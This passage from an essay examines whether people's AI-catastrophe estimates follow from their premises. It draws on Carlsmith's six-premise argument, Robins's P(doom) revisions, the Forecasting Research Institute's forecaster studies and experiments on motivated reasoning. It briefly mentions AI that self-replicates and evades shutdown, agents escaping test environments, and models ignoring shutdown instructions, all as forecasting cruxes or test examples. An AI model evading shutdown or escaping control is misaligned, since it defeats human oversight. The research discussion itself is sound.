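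They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the chance that it arrives by then and causes such a catastrophe by 2200 is 2.4%. This is compatible with the 1% figure for 2070, because the catastrophe has an extra 130 years to happen and need not follow Carlsmith's six steps.

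The survey question most useful for tracing the direction of reasoning was one the earlier reviewers had not received. It asked whether multiplying the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly, and if so, in which direction. Carlsmith's summary includes the wording but no tally of the answers. The answers would need careful reading anyway, because the question began with a warning that a chain of premises may bias the product downward. That warning gave forecasters a reason to report a higher direct estimate or to go back and raise a premise. A forecaster who reported no difference might have found one and removed it before answering.

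### The multiple stage fallacy

The warning concerned the *multiple stage fallacy*, an alleged tendency to get very low probabilities by splitting an event into many stages. Soares and Kokotajlo both raised it in their reviews. Part of the complaint is that people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, which Carlsmith had acknowledged. Someone who never goes above 80% for any premise cannot get more than about 26% from six premises, or 11% from ten, whatever the evidence about AI.

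Soares also objected that Carlsmith had split up the wrong outcome. In his view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so its probability should be the one calculated as a product. If the same cautious person gives 80% to each of six conditions for survival, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The caution that set a maximum on this person's estimate of catastrophe now sets a minimum, though they have learned nothing new. One reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised a similar concern based on the total alone, pointing out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the reader found "an awful lot of confidence".

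The complaint also covers the other hazard Carlsmith acknowledged, forgetting the earlier premises, and an invented case shows how large that error can be. Suppose AI is either treacherous or manageable, with even chances. In a treacherous world each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in a manageable world each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every premise is at 50%, and a careless forecaster multiplies the four to get 6%. But once the first premise turns out true, the world is probably treacherous, and the second premise rises to 82%. The third then rises to 89% and the fourth to 90%:

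0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.33

The right answer is about five times the careless one. To find it, forecasters have to imagine that they were wrong about the world in a particular way, which most people do badly.

Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if the premises are necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Direct estimates can also go wrong, because people can find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that intuition overestimates risk when many conditional probabilities are multiplied, because one low probability is enough to make the product low. If each of six probabilities independently had a 20% chance of being very low, at least one would be very low in 74% of cases. Low-risk worlds may therefore be common, but this does not lower the average risk, because when the probabilities vary independently,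 the average of their product equals the product of their averages.

The better defence of decomposition is that it shows where people disagree. The totals alone, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, don't show that the superforecasters thought alignment more likely to be difficult than he did. Nearly all their optimism concerned what happens after AI systems start misbehaving, so arguing about timelines would be a poor way to change their minds.

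The dispute matters for the direction of reasoning because a person can work backward from a conclusion without misstating any probability, by choosing which conditions to list. An optimist can list many conditions that catastrophe requires, and a pessimist can list many that survival requires. Each can then estimate every probability honestly, and each product will match its total.

### Totals that moved

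Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year after the report, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. He could have reached that figure by raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to about 56% each, or by raising premise 3 alone to 78%. But when he compared his estimates with the superforecasters' in October 2023, he still used his original values for all six premises. In a later essay, he writes that he now puts less weight on his gut's comparatively sceptical view of doom. If that contributed to the increase, the increase could reflect a correction to how he had been setting all the premises, rather than a change to any one of them.

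Liam Robins has left a fuller trail. In June 2025, when he was a mathematics student at George Washington University, Robins, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, assigned probabilities to a list of claims on which the catastrophe argument might fail, such as that AGI isn't coming by 2040 (15%) or that people can align a superintelligence (20%). These worked out to a 30.63% chance of doom. He then multiplied by three correction factors:

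- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom have failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters put the risk very low
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials seemed to think we would be fine

The result was 2.76%. Later that month he raised the first-stage figure to 37.5%, and the same three factors turned it into 3.38%.

Before making this estimate, Robins thought the risk was between 1% and 5%, a range he says he got "mostly through vibes". He acknowledged that landing in the middle of that range would look like confirmation bias, but promised that he had not set out to confirm anything. A reader named Jason, without accusing him of bad faith, pointed out that the three factors multiply to 0.09. The answer therefore had to lie between 0% and 9%, whatever Robins thought about AI. Jason also guessed that Robins would have picked different factors if the first stage had come out differently.

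A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026), Robins described the step in a way that seems to support Jason. He recalled that the 37.5% "seemed far too high", so he reduced it with the factors. On the unsound reading, this is only backward inference, in which he disliked a number, looked for reasons to shrink it, and stopped when he was back where he had started. All three of his reasons lowered the estimate. He also took the superforecasters' average, 0.12%, from a study that had deliberately recruited sceptics, as one commenter noted. An arithmetic error lowered his estimate further. A Bayes factor multiplies the *odds* (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), but Robins multiplied the probability. His cut from 37.5% to 3.38% shrinks the odds about 17-fold, while his factors, applied correctly, would have shrunk them 11-fold and left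 him at 5.1%.

On the sound reading, the 37.5% seemed too high because the first stage covered only Robins's own view of the arguments and left out what well-informed people thought, which made the figure too high. Someone who has taken in that evidence over the years may have a better intuition than the first-stage product, so when the two clash, it makes sense to ask what the product omits. Robins gave this explanation himself in July 2025 on the *Doom Debates* podcast, in the episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. When the host, Liron Shapira, asked him to forget the mathematics and name his intuitive figure, he said 3%. Shapira found the match interesting, and Robins brought up motivated reasoning before Shapira could. He thought the causation ran the other way, because he had already been thinking in terms of these factors and they were why his intuition was 3%.

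Nobody can tell from the finished calculation whether Robins invented factors to protect a low number, but some of what he did afterwards counts in his favour. When he read research by Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents, he cut his probability of alignment by default from 40% to 15% and let the total rise without changing the factors. Under Shapira's questioning he weakened all three factors and got 8%, well outside his starting range. His gut estimate at the end was about 5%, so neither figure had simply followed the other. He also gave up the third factor, which should have been harder if he had invented it only to protect a low number. He had said he would make it much weaker if people inside the AI companies began to signal worry. By August 2026 they had, and he dropped it, citing a statement on loss-of-control risks signed by more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies.

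The 2026 calculation again starts from his claims about AI, which now give 42.22%. He abandoned the factor for failed predictions as well, partly because nobody could be alive to observe a past extinction. In place of the superforecaster factor he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old factors, 42.22% would have become 3.80%. So less than half a point of the 14-point rise since 2025 comes from Robins's premises about AI, and the rest comes from how he treats other people's opinions. He says that most of the increase comes from the change of method and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would put him at 9%, and a weight of 40% at 26%. Backward inference can most easily influence choices like this one, where a person has little to go on except how the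 answer looks. Most plausibly, Robins adjusts his premises and some of the corrections in response to evidence, but his sense of a reasonable total probably helped set the size of the corrections.

### Premises that speakers leave out

Robins wrote down far more of his reasoning than most people do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what people said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Several language models extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the premises for them, and human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. The models found 1,943 conclusions, with a median of five premises in each chain of reasoning. For 76.0% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated and the models had to infer it.

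Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argued that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the missing premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and he would surely agree with it. But they inferred such premises by assuming that the speaker's reasoning was meant to be coherent and looking for whatever would connect the stated premises to the conclusion. This is a reasonable way to interpret a speaker, but it means the interpreter is reasoning backward from the conclusion. The completed argument will therefore tend to support its conclusion whether or not the speaker ever thought of the missing premise.

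Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments and about a third of their causal claims unstated, but fewer than a tenth of their factual claims. Causal claims were also the most common source of disagreement about existential risk, so a good part of what divides the two sides goes unstated. When a person's total looks unsupported by their stated premises, it may rest on something they thought too obvious to mention.

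Pessimistic conclusions also came with more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, they added the extra premises to answer a doubtful audience, and those premises may have played no part in forming their opinions. Optimists addressing worried safety researchers would presumably also argue at greater length. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they caution that the reasoning people express need not match the private reasoning that produced their opinion.

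## Whether estimates moved when premises did

A published argument shows what someone believed when they wrote it. If their catastrophe estimate rests on their premises, it should change when those premises do. One way to check is to follow the same people as they learn more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, did this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The same team later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

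Eleven participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had earlier given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom FRI expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which the two summarized each other's views. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics' median estimate only rose from 0.10% to 0.12% (the figure Robins later borrowed), and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Field's suggestion that sceptics haven't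 encountered the arguments therefore doesn't explain these eleven sceptics' low estimates.

### Who moved, and why they said they did

The medians make the participants look more stubborn than they were. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one stayed put, so most of the movement cancelled out. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, another from 0.1% to 0.02%. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 changed their number. For comparison, when *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists whether such projects had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. (It is easier to adjust a probability by a few points than to tell a colleague that one has changed one's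 mind, so the two results aren't quite comparable.)

Many of the stated reasons fit forward inference. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who changed their estimates cited the response of governments and the public. One of them lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%, explaining that their original model had not really included regulation. Another had reasoned from how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species extinct, and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding the record less bleak than expected. A sceptic lowered theirs from 1.5% to 1% to match a calculation made for another question.

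Another sceptic had directly estimated the risk at 0.2%, but working through Carlsmith's premises gave about a hundredth of that. The participant admitted to hedging upward, partly out of a dislike of forecasting 0%, and halved the direct estimate to 0.1%. That is still about fifty times the product of the premises, so something other than the premises had more influence on the estimate.

None of this proves that people changed their estimates for the reasons they gave. FRI didn't control the news, and anyone who wanted to change their estimate for another reason could have found plenty to cite in those two months.

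### What people said would move them

One sceptic, at 0.000001%, wondered how likely the events of the next seven years were to change that figure. The answer seemed to be about 50%, with any change almost certainly upward. The participant concluded that the figure was already too low and multiplied it by ten. (A second tenfold increase followed, with, by the participant's own account, very little logic behind it.)

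The first step was sound, because a person's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. FRI used this principle to look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. For each question, participants gave their catastrophe estimate, the probability of a "yes", and a *conditional forecast*, meaning their catastrophe estimate supposing the answer is yes.

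In an example from the report, a concerned participant's estimate is 25%, and there is a 20% chance that the crux event happens. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it does and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.2% + 23.8% = 25%

The numbers agree because FRI calculated one of them from the other three. It never asked forecasters for their estimate in the case where the event does not happen, and instead used whatever value makes the sum come out right. The sum would therefore be correct whether a forecaster answered honestly, rationalized, or entered numbers at random.

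A set of answers fails the check only if the number calculated from it is impossible, for instance below zero. FRI asked participants to revise such answers. It dropped six of the 647 sets because they were still impossible after revision or the participants declined to revise them, and seven more because they implied exactly 0% or 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues take the total of 13 dropped sets, or 2%, as a sign that the participants were competent and made a few honest mistakes.

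This test hardly constrains the concerned group, though. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% and a crux at 20% can give any conditional forecast and pass, because even if the crux made catastrophe certain, it would contribute only 20%. A sceptic at 0.1% has to keep the conditional forecast for the same crux at or below 0.5%. The question with the most dropped sets, four, asked whether the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe would reach 5%. A sceptic who gives that a 5% chance, and would then raise their own estimate to 5%, is committed to an overall estimate of at least 0.25%.

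This sceptic can fix the inconsistency by raising the catastrophe estimate, which is forward inference, or by deciding that the superforecasters are less likely to change their minds or less worth following, which is backward inference. Either change would pass the check. The public data package, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, contains one estimate, one crux probability and one conditional forecast for each person and crux, so it does not show which number a participant changed to fix an inconsistency. It includes a warning that people's catastrophe estimates changed from crux to crux during the study. The conditional forecasts were therefore almost always possible, but this reveals very little about what the estimates were based on.

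### How much a crux is worth

FRI ranked the cruxes by *value of information*, the amount by which someone expects an answer to improve their forecast. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the estimate after the answer, the improvement is

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of the question is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, with logarithms to base 10, D is 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not:

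0.20 × 0.054 + 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.013

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. On the same measure, the best crux was worth roughly 5% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

The table gives the group medians for four of the questions. Each entry is a separate median, so the entries in a row may not average out to the group's estimate.

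| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their catastrophe estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The superforecasters' median estimate reaches 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
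| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most valuable one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their conclusions. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason these questions were so valuable is that a change of mind among trusted people would mean surprising new information had emerged. Conformity could also explain it. In either case, someone who learned only that their peers had changed their estimates would change their own first and then work out which premises must have been wrong. This backward inference is sound if the peers were responding to new information.

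The question about self-replication was one of the best for bringing the two sides together, but FRI calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

One difficulty is that people disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. A sceptic with the alias Kim would rise from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that copies itself and hides would be frightening to have by 2030. Ume, in the concerned group, would fall from 60% to 3%, reasoning that nobody sensible would test a dangerous system so openly, and that a system which displayed these abilities without exploiting them would probably be aligned.

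An existing estimate can also affect how a person imagines the event. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried forecaster pictures an AI that defies governments trying to switch it off, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory test that only technically meets the wording. This backward influence is subtle because it changes what the premise means to the person before they assign it a probability.

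A correlation between two forecasts can mislead about whether people hold one because of the other, as a question about economic growth shows. Participants estimated the probability that world output would, in some year by 2070, exceed its previous record by at least 15%. The concerned participants' answers ran from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. Across all 22 people, these probabilities correlated 0.72 with the catastrophe estimates, almost exactly the figure in the invented survey. But only ten of the 22 said that such explosive growth would raise their catastrophe estimate. Eight said it would lower it, some perhaps because a world with a booming economy has so far survived its AI, and four said it would make no difference.

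Part of the correlation comes from how FRI recruited participants. It chose two camps with opposite estimates, so any question that divides the camps will correlate with the estimate. The answers also don't isolate the effect of growth, because most participants seem to have considered everything else they would learn about the world from such growth. Still, at least for the eight, expecting growth cannot have been a simple reason for a high estimate.

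### When AI progress surprised the forecasters

The sceptics came from a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, and neither group changed the other's estimates much.

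AI then advanced faster than either group expected. Superforecasters had thought that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had said 2030. It happened in 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, according to the machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. A similar summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the average probability for the AI advances that did occur at 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts. These figures are second-hand, but like the Olympiad dates, they show superforecasters underestimating AI progress more than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* nevertheless finds the two groups about equally accurate overall, across 38 questions that had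 resolved by mid-2025.

Events have thus weakened a premise, at least for anyone who thought catastrophe unlikely because AI progress would be slow. If their estimate depended on that premise, the estimate should have gone up.

To see whether catastrophe estimates moved when their premises did, a researcher needs to ask the same people the same question more than once. The 2.13% refers to mass death by 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% to extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, and the 1% from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises to a loss of human control by 2070. Any difference or match between these figures could come from the wording or the choice of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that the panel's eighth wave was the first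 to collect updates on a question from its first wave, in summer 2025. With repeated answers from the same person, a researcher can see whether someone whose timeline shortened also raised their catastrophe estimate.

The cruxes from 2023 allow an even more direct check, because participants said in advance how their estimates would change. Many of these questions can resolve "yes" at any time but generally can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Early resolutions will therefore mostly be "yes", and will test the conditional forecasts participants gave rather than the ones FRI calculated for them. If evaluators announce the self-replication finding and Kim still says 0.02%, then either the finding was not really a crux for Kim or something else offset it.

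### Why an estimate might stay where it was

Suppose the superforecasters of 2022 answered the same question today and their median was still about 2%. They might have reasoned backward from their estimate. A forecaster who is sure that disasters on this scale are very rare could learn that AI is advancing quickly and conclude that alignment must be easier than it had seemed, or that institutions will react faster. A change in these other premises without any news about them would suggest backward reasoning.

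On the disposition account, the original 2% came from a general expectation that the world will cope with its problems, and an AI winning a mathematics medal does not change that expectation. The forecaster corrects the premise about AI progress and leaves the other premises and the estimate as they were. The premises would then multiply to more than the stated estimate, and the forecaster would feel no need to close the gap until someone pointed it out.

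The third possibility is that the estimates never depended much on the premise. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median in the concerned group was 88%. If catastrophe requires such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would multiply the sceptics' median estimate by only 1.11, from 0.12% to 0.13%. The sceptics' main arguments were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is very hard. Fast progress in mathematics or programming is little evidence about either.

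This explanation has a limit, because the sceptics did rely on slow AI progress in another way. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the sceptics gave only a 7.6% chance of such a disaster before 2100, while the concerned group gave 35%. If AI is arriving sooner than the sceptics thought, some of their later risk should move into this century. A sceptic who accepts the faster pace but keeps the same estimate for 2100 needs a reason to keep the later dates, such as a belief that robots and factories will take centuries to catch up with software.

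Offsetting news could also keep the estimate stable. If better AI doubles the probability of a dangerous system and new regulation halves the probability that society fails to contain it, the product of the two stays the same. Backward inference can also lower one premise as another rises, but here the fall has its own evidence, which should also persuade people with no low estimate to protect. The policy response of 2023 meets that condition fairly well, since three concerned participants cited it when they lowered their estimates.

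The third explanation seems the strongest for most sceptics when the news is only about AI capabilities. It follows from numbers they gave before most of the surprises, and it doesn't assume a hidden motive. It explains less when progress moves their whole timetable forward.

Rosenberg and colleagues give more weight to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. A worldview like either of these can be a disposition, but it can also be a very general premise. Someone who checks how often predictions of rapid change have come true, and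 bases an estimate of AI risk on the result, is reasoning forward from evidence.

Personality would be a clearer example of disposition. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. But nobody in the study took a personality test, and the sceptics were mostly experienced forecasters, who may have been used to this sort of work.

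Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, come closest to arguing that forecasters reasoned backward from their estimates. They find the failure to converge in 2022 less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, rather than weighing it methodically, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be proved wrong. In support, they report that people very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

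Both findings have possible innocent explanations. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. People who work mostly with worried colleagues will overestimate how common worry is, however they arrived at their own estimates. If the lack of feedback does encourage forecasters to confirm what they already believe, it should affect the sceptics as well, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at one in a million will not live to see the result either.

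## Changing the conclusion and watching the premises

The news that reached participants during FRI's 2023 study could affect both their premises and their estimates. An experimenter can separate these effects by changing only the catastrophe estimate and then asking about the premises. If the premises change to match, the person has reasoned backward. Forward inference and the disposition account both predict no change in the premises.

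The manipulation has to change the participant's estimate without giving any evidence about the premises beyond what a person could infer from the new estimate. Telling a participant that a panel of forecasters puts the risk at 20% can meet both conditions. But if the experimenter adds that the panel had been reading about AI agents that escaped their test environments, the participant learns something about alignment directly, and even someone who only reasons forward would change the premise.

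Leaked evidence produces the same results as backward inference, so an experimenter who overlooks a leak will think the experiment has worked. One check is to give a separate group the same material with the 20% estimate blanked out. If their premises also shift, the material is leaking evidence.

The closest existing experiments concern debates, lawsuits, capital punishment and runaway trolleys, so each needs some adapting.

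### Assigning people a side

Lawyers tend to predict outcomes that favour their own clients, but they have some choice of clients and may take the cases they already believe in. People who work on AI safety or build AI systems also chose their work, and their beliefs may have led them to it rather than resulted from it. Assigning sides at random removes this problem.

In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters at four international competitions that assign sides by lot. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area (Europe's zone without border checks) had more disadvantages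 than advantages for their country. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

At the start of the competitions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After the 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. The gap was still 5 points after an hour of debate, and about four-fifths of that remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap was about half as large among experienced debaters, so practice seems to reduce it but not eliminate it.

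The debaters knew that chance had picked their side, so they could learn nothing about the Schengen Area from the assignment. Random assignment is still a flawed way to manipulate the conclusion, because a debater who has to argue for a side will look for arguments that support it. Before the debate, debaters at the two online competitions could think of 6.4 arguments on average, only 2.8 of them for the other side. If those arguments changed their factual beliefs, and the factual beliefs then changed their view of the motion, they reasoned forward from lopsided evidence. Schwardmann and colleagues find that this uneven search explains part of the effect.

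An older experiment gives a better idea of when the bias enters. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate over a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them too. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded (the actual award was $30,560), with a small bonus for a close guess, and judged what settlement would be fair. They then tried to settle, losing money to legal fees for as long as they disagreed.

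Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony. The others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. Learning the role first pushed the two sides' guesses about the judge apart by about $25,500, according to Schwardmann and colleagues' figures. People who learned their role late had no side to favour when they guessed. They did have one when they negotiated, with the same money at stake, but they still settled more often. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

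The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. They call the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis of the new data favours a model with no effect. They also estimate that early role knowledge affects settlement only through the weights people give to the legal arguments, which are the closest thing in the experiment to premises.

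If the hypothesis is right, an expert who was already convinced that AI was dangerous, or that it was harmless, when she read the main arguments ten years ago may have interpreted all of them to fit that belief. Changing her estimate today could then have no effect on her premises, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she doesn't reason backward. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing participants' estimates before showing them material they haven't seen, such as a new technical report.

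### Searching for reasons or reinterpreting them

An experimenter can test whether uneven search is responsible by making people search on the other side as well. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the motorcycle case again with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award exceeded defendants' by about $21,800 among students who hadn't listed weaknesses, but by only about $4,700 among those who had, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In earlier work, warning people about the bias had done nothing, because they expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune.

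Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a similar instruction to some of their 468 law students. The instruction reduced bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award but not in their judgements of what would be fair. They also describe a study in which thinking about weaknesses did not correct practising lawyers' overconfidence about real cases. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous, or on its being safe, may resemble those lawyers more than the students.

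Stark and Milyavsky also found a stronger bias in students with a high need for closure, who prefer any clear answer to ambiguity. A disposition can therefore affect how strongly a person reasons backward, but the disposition account makes a different claim.

People can weigh the same evidence differently. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) assigned 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe. The students had 20 minutes to outline a pleading. Their role then ended, and they could earn €5 by correctly predicting how a real court had decided. The "prosecutors" were 14 percentage points more likely than the "defenders" to predict a conviction, and on average they rated the probability of guilt 16 points higher. In a later experiment, a €100 reward did not remove the bias.

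Engel and Glöckner attribute most of this to *coherence shifts*, in which people change their ratings of separate considerations to fit the conclusion they are forming. The students mainly played down the evidence against their side. The ratings were disguised by having students judge similar claims in unrelated stories before they knew about the theft. For example, they judged how far to trust a bystander who is 95% sure that he saw a particular person bringing flowers for a colleague. After the case, they judged the matching evidence about the theft. The students would have struggled to guess the purpose of a question about flowers, or to remember their answer when the same point came up later.

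A version for AI risk could combine these designs, using participants who know little about the subject. Some would be randomly assigned a side, for or against the claim that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and then read a balanced dossier. The rest would read the dossier before being assigned a side. Half of each group would list the best points against their own side. Everyone would then stop representing their assigned side, give their own catastrophe estimate and rate the premises. They would be paid for accuracy on questions with known answers, such as how often the models in a published test ignored an instruction to shut down.

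Some premises could be disguised as questions about another industry. For example, participants might have estimated weeks earlier how often a drug company that suspects a flaw in its product delays the launch. If those who argued for catastrophe now give a lower estimate, arguing for that conclusion has changed even their general beliefs. If the differences on every premise disappear among people who listed opposing points, uneven search probably caused them. Any differences that remain would suggest reinterpretation.

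Two precautions from the debating study would help. Across their three main surveys, Schwardmann and colleagues asked each debater different factual questions, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer, and they used several questions for every motion. Using several questions matters because the effect varied a lot between topics. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, it was more than three times the average. An AI experiment with a single premise could easily use one that is unusually easy or hard to shift.

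### Changing only what people approve of

An experimenter can also change people's moral view of an action without giving them new facts about its effects. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto had participants read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay contained information about the costs or benefits of executions, but readers' beliefs about those costs and benefits shifted to support the essay's moral position. Someone persuaded that the state may not kill, for example, would also come to think that executions do less good.

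For AI, one essay might argue that creating minds superior to our own is wrong in itself, and another that it is a noble continuation of human creativity. The experimenter would then ask readers how hard they expect alignment to be and how fast they expect institutions to react.

Such essays are hard to write because sentences that read like moral claims can also make factual ones. "Nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives" implies that AI is a gamble with everyone's lives. "Companies are racing ahead without our consent" describes how companies behave, so it is evidence about premise 2 on Carlsmith's list, the incentives to build. Even an essay without such factual claims might lead readers to suppose that its writer knows of some danger. The experimenter could ask independent readers to mark every sentence that would change their mind about a premise, then cut those sentences.

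The AI case also differs from capital punishment, where the conclusion is that an action is right or wrong and beliefs about deterrence are premises for it. If the conclusion is that people should not build advanced AI, the catastrophe estimate is itself one of the premises. An essay that raises both the estimate and the perceived difficulty of alignment shows that moral disapproval can change factual beliefs. But disapproval may have changed each of them separately, as a disposition would, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the estimate affects beliefs about its premises.

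### Telling people that they gave a different answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to study *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been changed. People rated moral statements in a paper survey, and the trick secretly reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

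A follow-up by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), tested whether such people had really changed their minds. Participants gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the issues again a week later, their attitudes remained shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

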